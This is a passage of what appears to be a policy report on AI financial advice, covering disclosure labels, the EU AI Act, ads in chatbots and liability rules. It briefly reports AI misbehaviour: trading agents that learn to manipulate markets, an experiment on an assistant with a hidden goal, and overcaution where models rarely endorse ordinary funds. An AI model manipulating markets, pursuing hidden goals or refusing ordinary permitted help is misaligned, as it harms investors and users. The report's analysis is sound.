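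The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers may be an exception, since the message moved them about three points less when it carried the AI label than when it carried the human one.

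The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain AI label would have been. The messages were also factual arguments about policies on which few people have firm views, and readers had no money at stake. In the Ontario Securities Commission's advice experiment, which is closer to investing, people also followed suggestions about equally whether the label named an AI or a human.

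Results from earlier studies are more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Similarly, an investor can think less of an adviser and still buy what it recommends.

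A label is even less likely to deter people when AI is the selling point, as it was for the Morocoin clubs.

### Statements about reliability

AI assistants often display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the same notice appears under correct and wrong answers, it can't help an investor tell them apart.

Cain's dissertation tested whether warnings protect people from misleading figures. The 112 participants answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a vague warning, modelled on financial firms' small print, that the source may have been trying to influence them. Others learned that the source wanted a high answer, that it wanted a low one, or that the figure was random. The suggested figures pulled people's answers strongly towards them, and none of the warnings made a significant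 difference. The questions were not about investing or AI, but an invented share valuation from a chatbot could influence an investor in the same way.

More specific warnings have worked better. In the Ontario trial, a plug-in that flagged particular offers reduced investment in scams much more than general guidance given beforehand. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be to note, next to a revenue figure, that it could not find that figure in the company's accounts.

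Publishing a model's overall accuracy rate could mislead investors, because misleading information about the user can sharply reduce the model's accuracy. An investor relying on the published rate could not tell whether their own chat history had made the assistant less reliable.

A statement about legal status might be more useful, because it would correct a common mistaken belief among young investors that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Before answering a question about their savings, a chatbot could tell them that nobody will compensate them if the advice is bad. It is unclear whether they would then act differently.

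### Why fraudsters can ignore the rules

People who invent a trading platform and forge its licences will not add an honest label to their messages. A disclosure rule gives prosecutors one more charge against them, but finding them is usually the harder problem. Even a tout who discloses honestly may still make money, as stock spammers did despite the admissions in their fine print.

Labels could also make unlabelled fraud look more trustworthy. Among readers in the Gallegos study who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought AI had. If honest companies labelled all their AI writing, readers might assume that a person had written everything else. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to present labels to the public as a defence against scams.

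A licensed broker, by contrast, has a known address, records that a regulator can inspect and a licence to lose. Its conflicts of interest are often legal, so without a duty to disclose them it might have no reason to mention them.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 makes the first kind of disclosure, that AI is involved, a legal duty. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output, and that period ended on 2 December. These are the duties most relevant to investors:

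| Duty | Who must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | A broker's chatbot |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | An AI-made promotional video |
| Label deepfakes visibly | Deployer (whoever uses the AI professionally) | A fake celebrity endorsement |
| Label published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Investor information on a listed company's website |

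The last duty does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Checking only the spelling and grammar does not count as proper review.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. One clear notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial advice. A notice buried in the terms and conditions does not count. An AI agent that deals with people must also disclose whom it is acting for, which could help an investor who receives an unexpected message about a stock.

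Much of a touting campaign would still fall outside the text-labelling duty, because the Commission does not count messages in a small, closed chat group as published and generally excludes the text of advertisements. The separate duty to reveal a chatbot does not cover a person who uses AI to draft replies, reviews them properly and sends them personally. A fake "assistant" in an investment club could work that way.

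Deepfake advertisements are the clearest case that Article 50 does cover. The labelling duty applies to a company outside the EU that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU. But Article 50 does not require a platform that only distributes the advertisement to label it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). A fine of this size will not deter an anonymous group that has already broken more serious laws.

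Article 50 also does not require disclosure of financial incentives. A broker's chatbot can comply by saying that it is an AI, without mentioning that the broker earns more when customers trade. Investors have to rely on financial and consumer law for that disclosure.

### Advertisements inside AI assistants

AI companies that sell advertising have conflicts of interest of their own. ChatGPT now carries ads, and so does Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI ended a default block that had kept ads out of all conversations about financial advice. The company told Marketing Brew that it was not widely showing ads in these conversations but might show some in limited circumstances.

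OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved American advertisers to promote brokerages, investing services and financial planning, case by case. OpenAI may ask them for proof of a licence. It bars advertisements for "alternative investments", such as bullion, and for guaranteed returns. The lists of permitted and banned financial products do not mention crypto. Financial advertisements outside the US need OpenAI's specific approval.

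Several of the rules would obstruct the schemes described earlier. Advertisements may not link directly to a messaging group, which is how many investment clubs recruit, although a business's website may still offer messaging for contact. OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. That should protect someone desperate to recover a loss, but not someone overexcited about a stock.

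The policies require advertisements to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT itself. Users can therefore see that someone paid for the advertisement, but not whether the advertiser's money has influenced the answer above it. An influenced answer would be the more serious problem, because users may not suspect a hidden goal, as in the DeepMind experiment.

An OpenAI help page describes a feature that lets users share an advertisement with ChatGPT and ask questions about it. If someone asks whether an advertised broker is any good, OpenAI's product is assessing one of OpenAI's paying customers. The answer isn't necessarily biased, but the user would have good reason to want a reminder of the relationship at that point.

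Referral fees raise a similar problem. A website that advertises on ChatGPT and refers users to brokers must disclose, before collecting users' personal details, that another business will provide the service. The policy does not require it to disclose how much the broker pays. A comparison site could therefore comply while sending every user to whichever broker pays the most, unless a law or its own claims to impartiality prevented this.

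### What disclosure does when investors ignore it

Adding a disclosure to a chatbot's reply costs a broker almost nothing, while redesigning the business to remove a conflict of interest could cost a great deal. A regulator can also require disclosure without deciding which investments are good, and investors who want the information can use it.

A duty to disclose is also easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair. A regulator trying to show that a chatbot's praise of a fund was misleading may have to argue about forecasts and what a reasonable investor would have understood. It needs the payment record and the conversation to show that a broker concealed a payment. Section 17(b) already works this way for some paid promotions.

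Much of the benefit of disclosure may come from its effect on the firms that have to disclose. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research which found that when health and safety disclosures helped, it was more often because companies changed their behaviour than because the public did. A broker that has to publish what it earns from each fund its chatbot recommends may drop the most embarrassing arrangements to avoid bad press.

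Journalists, researchers and rival firms can use disclosures that ordinary investors skip. If brokers published these payments in a standard format, a researcher could ask each chatbot the same 500 questions and check whether the funds that paid more came up more often. Investors could have their own software run a similar check before they buy. Machine-readable marks under Article 50 could help platforms find AI-made advertisements, though someone running a private copy of a model could leave the marks out.

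The main risk is that regulators accept disclosure in place of stronger measures. Loewenstein and colleagues support giving people accurate information, but warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to remove conflicts of interest. The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have required brokers and advisers to remove such conflicts.

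## Who should be liable for harmful AI investment advice?

When an AI assistant recommends a bad investment, the investor may have nobody to recover the money from. The law doesn't treat a model as a person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no intent for a court to examine. The company that runs it may not have foreseen the recommendation. If promoters planted false information that led to the recommendation, they may be anonymous, abroad or out of money.

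Different parties need different liability rules. Fraud law suits people who tout investments, while brokers and advisers already owe their customers stricter duties. For companies that offer general AI assistants, negligence is probably the best rule, because it makes them liable for losses caused by their carelessness but not for every investment that goes wrong.

### One purchase under four rules

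Suppose a nurse has saved $50,000 for a house she hopes to buy in two years. She tells an AI assistant about her plan and asks whether to put the money into a small crypto token. Promoters who own the token have been filling public forums with a false story that a large bank is about to adopt it. The assistant searches the web, repeats the story as fact and calls the token a good buy. She invests the money, the promoters sell their tokens, and a week later hers are worth $5,000.

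Assistants usually warn against obvious frauds, but this token is real and the story is plausible. The provider did not know about the promotion and earned no money from the purchase.

| Rule | What the nurse must prove | Who would probably pay | Provider's likely response | Useful advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that she relied on | The touts, if anyone can find them | Very little change | Almost none |
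| Negligence | The provider owed her reasonable care and failed to take it | The provider, perhaps with a deduction for her own carelessness | Test the assistant and check claims about small assets | Some advice on obscure assets |
| Fiduciary duty | The provider was her adviser and did not act in her interest | The provider | Ask about users' finances, or stop making recommendations | Much of the personal advice from general assistants |
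| Strict liability | The assistant was defective, even if the provider took care | The provider, which would pass the cost on to users | Buy insurance and avoid risky subjects | Possibly most answers about specific investments |

Under every rule, she would also have to show that the advice caused her loss. If she had written "I'm buying this tonight, wish me luck" in the chat, the provider could cite it to argue that she would have bought the token whatever the assistant said.

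### Fraud without a guilty mind

The nurse has a strong fraud claim against the touts but a weak one against the provider, whose staff never saw the conversation. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators face the same difficulty with trading agents that learn on their own to manipulate markets. Rauterberg's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) concludes from a series of studies of trading algorithms that the problem for manipulation law is serious and imminent.

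One solution is to judge the people who deployed the AI instead. A US appeals court took this approach to the federal hacking law in August 2026. According to Techdirt, the court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the law restricts, though it can be hard to work out which person. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI has no intentions, courts should hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care.

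Rauterberg also discusses a US bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act. Roughly, the version introduced in the Senate in 2023 would have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable for its securities violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This would bring part of fraud law close to negligence, and the company would have to show that it took care.

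Without such a change, fraud law discourages providers from studying how often their assistants repeat touts' claims, because a study creates evidence of what the provider knew. A provider that never looks can plead ignorance, and the risk of being found reckless only partly offsets that advantage.

### Negligence and the airline chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not allow claims after travel.

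Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against the correct page, even though the chatbot had linked to it. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

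To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The nurse would find several of these harder to prove. Air Canada sold the tickets, and its chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, which the airline could easily have checked. The nurse's provider doesn't sell the token and couldn't simply look up whether it is a good buy. The ruling also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

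The provider would point to its notices that AI can make mistakes. Similar warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) explains that the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found that the host had offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken.

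The nurse's case differs because she was the user, and the assistant presented the story as fact in reply to her question. Still, she too would need evidence of what a careful provider does. Many US courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, but they make exceptions for some careless statements made to guide others in business.

English law leads to a similar distinction between companies. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on liability for AI, which does not bind courts. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that businesses can't escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which covers the draft, says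 that claims over careless false statements will probably depend on whether someone assumed responsibility for the information and whether relying on it was reasonable. A bank that puts its name on an investment assistant would struggle to deny responsibility, while the provider of a general assistant would have a better chance.

### What counts as carelessness

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for negligence that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

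$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose a provider could spend $2 million a year on a system that checks whether a small token has recently had a burst of promotion. If the system would prevent 100 losses of $45,000 each, it would save users $4.5 million a year, and a provider that left it out would be careless. If it would prevent only 20 such losses, or $900,000, leaving it out might be reasonable. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but the nurse would need evidence of what the check would cost and how much loss it would prevent.

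The provider holds nearly all of that evidence, including test results, complaints and records of similar conversations. A proposed EU directive would have helped claimants with this problem by introducing a duty to disclose information and presumptions about breach and causation that a company could rebut, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

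Some mistakes are easy to judge without the provider's records because anyone can look up the correct answer. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free account with an annual limit of £20,000. It is much less clear whether an assistant should have doubted a story about a bank and a token.

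A court could also reduce the nurse's damages because she put her house deposit into a single token. If it held her 40% responsible for the $45,000 loss, she would recover $27,000.

### Should the provider be a fiduciary?

Under a fiduciary duty, the nurse would not need to show that the assistant should have spotted the false story. An adviser's recommendation has to suit the client's goals. It also has to rest on a reasonable investigation of the investment, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* notes. The assistant had information that she needed the money in two years. Even if the bank had planned to adopt the token, telling her to put her whole deposit into it would have been terrible advice.

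The argument for extending this duty to AI is that people confide in an assistant much as they would in an adviser and often cannot judge its answers. MIT finance professor Andrew Lo says in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* that a duty to put clients' interests first has "no teeth" without personal liability. Sebastian Benthall of New York University asks in PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice* whether people can rely on a product when no company behind it owes them such a duty.

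In an earlier debate about social media, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its shareholders profit from exploiting them. This would be a problem for an assistant that earned money by steering users towards advertisers. But many investment advisers have shareholders too, and the law still makes them put clients first, so the objection is better seen as a reason to limit what an AI fiduciary can sell.

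Treating the provider as an adviser under federal law would not get the nurse her money back. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act lets clients cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but not sue for damages. She might get back a $20 subscription, but to recover the $45,000 she would need a claim under state law or a regulator willing to act for her.

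A bill in New York would give users a right to sue when a chatbot does the work of a licensed professional. According to Dechert, users could claim their actual losses, and a company could not avoid liability by telling them they were talking to AI. The bill would apply to companies that run a chatbot but not to those that only license the underlying technology (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

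The bill might not help investors. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, told Fortune that it would apply to unlicensed financial advice (Roberts, 2026, *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*). But Yolin describes it as covering law and the professions licensed under the state's Education Law, such as medicine. New York does not license investment advisers under that law. The bill has been in the Senate's Rules Committee since June 2026 (LegiScan, 2025, *NY S07263*).

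### Strict liability and financial loss

Under strict liability, the nurse wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but the rule can't reasonably cover every loss that follows AI advice. Suppose a token is equally likely to double in price or become worthless. Someone who invested $50,000 would break even on average. If the provider had to refund losses, the same person would gain $50,000 half the time and lose nothing otherwise, an average gain of $25,000 at the provider's expense. People would have good reason to ask an assistant about the riskiest investments they could find.

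A workable strict liability rule would therefore have to cover only defective advice. But deciding whether a recommendation was defective means asking what a competent assistant would have said, which is close to the question in a negligence case. Strict liability works better for clear malfunctions. If a customer tells a trading agent to buy $500 of a fund and it buys $50,000, the error is clear without deciding what good advice would have been.

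The EU has just made product liability much stronger for software, but not for losses like the nurse's. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers software that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims need not prove fault. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, courts can presume there is one as long as the victim shows that it is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

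The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. Its recitals specifically exclude "pure economic loss". The nurse might have a claim for lost data if a defective AI agent deleted the only copy of the key to her crypto wallet, but she would have none under the directive if it told her to buy a worthless token. National contract and negligence laws would still apply. British product liability law does not currently cover pure software, according to CMS, and the Law Commission is reviewing it.

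### Is a chatbot's answer a product, or speech?

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. A federal court in Florida let the main claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the court held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a final ruling.

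OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the objection that such lawsuits threaten users' freedom to receive information and developers' freedom of speech.

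Even if the law treats chatbots as products, this may not help investors much, because the leading cases are about death and injury and American product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses. The closest parallel to bad investment advice is probably a July 2026 suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes the suit. No one seems to have brought a comparable suit over investments yet.

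Providers might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. The nurse's provider could argue that the false story came from the touts. This would be a good defence if the assistant had only listed links to their posts, but the assistant wrote "a good buy" itself.

No court has settled how far section 230 covers such answers. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that early chatbot cases have mostly concerned design, care and ordinary defamation law instead. OpenAI chose not to use section 230 as a defence in *Walters*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests a reason. If a developer tests the defence, a court could rule that AI output isn't speech at all, and developers would then lose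 their free speech protection as well.

### Penalties that depend on prevention

Tom Lin would rely on regulators more than on lawsuits by investors. In an Ohio State Law Journal article, summarised in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, he proposes stronger penalties and incentives to make financial firms manage the risks of AI. He models these on the US sentencing guidelines for organisations, which give each company a culpability score.

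Under those guidelines, a company starts with 5 points. It can gain points if senior managers were involved, and can lose 3 if it had an effective compliance programme. At 5 points, a court multiplies a base fine by between 1 and 2, and at 2 points by between 0.4 and 0.8. A company with a base fine of $10 million would face $10 million to $20 million without an effective compliance programme, and $4 million to $8 million with one. The lower fine gives the company a strong reason to test its chatbot before anything goes wrong.

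Critics of regulation by enforcement object that firms may get different penalties for the same conduct and can't tell in advance what the law requires. According to The Regulatory Review, Lin accepts that regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties. Firms might also produce impressive compliance documents without making their chatbots any safer, so a reduction in penalties should depend on test results.

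Lin's proposal targets asset managers, brokers and similar firms, so it may not cover the provider of a general-purpose assistant. Fines go to the government unless a regulator sets up a fund for victims.

Other scholars prefer a lighter approach. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) reports that a scholar named Wang agrees with critics that the SEC's abandoned conflict-of-interest proposal was too broad, and favours transparency, investor choice and targeted enforcement. But experiments on disclosure give little reason to think transparency would have protected the nurse.

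### Banks and platforms

When the fraudster has disappeared, a bank or an advertising platform may be the only company left that could have prevented the loss. Britain has gone furthest in making banks pay. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick customers into making domestic bank transfers. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

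The scheme has been good at compensating people. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the scheme's first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in the scams it covered. There is less evidence that the scheme has prevented investment scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to investment scams through transfers authorised by the victim rose by 55% to about £98 million in the first half of 2025. Losses might have risen more without the scheme, but refunds alone haven't solved the problem.

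The British rule would probably not help the nurse, even if she lived in the UK. She sent money to her own account at a crypto exchange and received the tokens she paid for. The rule doesn't cover transfers to an account the customer controls or purchases that simply turn out badly. Someone who sent a bank transfer directly to a fake trading platform would have a much better claim. Refund rules therefore do more for victims of investment confidence scams than for people who buy a pumped asset.

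Britain's scheme also puts the whole cost on payment firms, although many scams start with an advertisement that a platform was paid to show. The Online Safety Act 2023 will require the largest platforms to keep out fraudulent paid advertisements, but only once the regulator, Ofcom, has completed a code of practice.

The EU plans to share fraud losses more widely. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation. Banks will have to refund customers when a fraudster impersonates the bank, and cover losses when their own fraud controls fall short. Platforms will have to repay banks if they knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it. Financial advertisers will have to show the largest platforms that they are authorised. It is too early to know how well these rules will work.

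Australia relies on prevention more than automatic refunds. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, can require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, with maximum penalties of more than A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed to meet its duties. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, which suggests that co-operation between government and industry can help. The fall is not evidence that the new penalties work, because it happened before the law passed.

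### Which rule fits which company?

Liability should depend on what each company knew and could control. A broker or adviser that offers a chatbot knows its customers, chooses the chatbot's instructions and earns money from the customers' investments, so it should owe them the same duty as when a human employee advises them. A start-up that builds an investment adviser on someone else's model should owe that duty too. The model's developer should usually be liable only if it was careless itself, for example by hiding a known defect.

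The provider of a general assistant falls between these cases. It controls the model and can test it, but it usually has no stake in what the user buys and may know little about their finances. Negligence is a good standard for these providers, as long as claimants can get their test results. A fiduciary duty would be more appropriate if the provider took payment to promote investments or marketed the assistant as a personal adviser.

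Banks and platforms should mainly be liable for failing to act on warning signs. A platform that keeps running a deepfake advertisement after several reports does so by choice, but a bank that processes an ordinary transfer to a registered exchange may have seen no warning signs.

### Would liability take cheap advice away from poorer investors?

The strongest reason to limit providers' liability is that AI could advise people whom human advisers ignore. The Bretton Woods Committee's *The Use of Generative AI to Provide Financial Advice* points out that an AI adviser can serve people who fall below the usual account minimums, because each extra customer costs almost nothing to serve. Roberts reports that Robinhood's AI-based service, which human advisers oversee, costs customers about $250 a year on average. If liability led companies to withdraw such services, some people would go back to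 social media for tips.

The provider's cost depends heavily on how often careless advice causes a loss. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about investments each year, and one in 10,000 has a valid claim for $45,000. The provider would pay $45 million, or $4.50 per user, which is a small addition to the price of a $250 service. At one in 1,000, the cost would be $45 per user, and a company might well stop answering investment questions from free users.

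Poorer users could also subsidise richer ones. If everyone pays the same $4.50, a person with $1,000 to invest pays as much for protection as a person with $200,000. A cap on claims, like the £85,000 limit in Britain's refund scheme, would reduce this subsidy and make the provider's costs easier to predict.

Liability could also make assistants too cautious. The models in Powdthavee's experiment endorsed ordinary funds less than half the time, even without a new threat of lawsuits. Roberts reports that the prospect of the New York bill is already making developers more careful. More caution can be an improvement, since the "very objective and factual" manner Robinhood describes in its AI is better than flattery, but refusing to explain an index fund doesn't protect investors.

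A safe harbour could preserve most of the useful advice by protecting providers from negligence claims when their assistants give accurate general guidance on paying off expensive debt, keeping emergency savings or choosing diversified low-cost funds. The ordinary standard of care would still apply when an assistant recommends a particular small stock or token. Many people with little money need general guidance most, and they would lose very little if assistants became reluctant to recommend obscure tokens.
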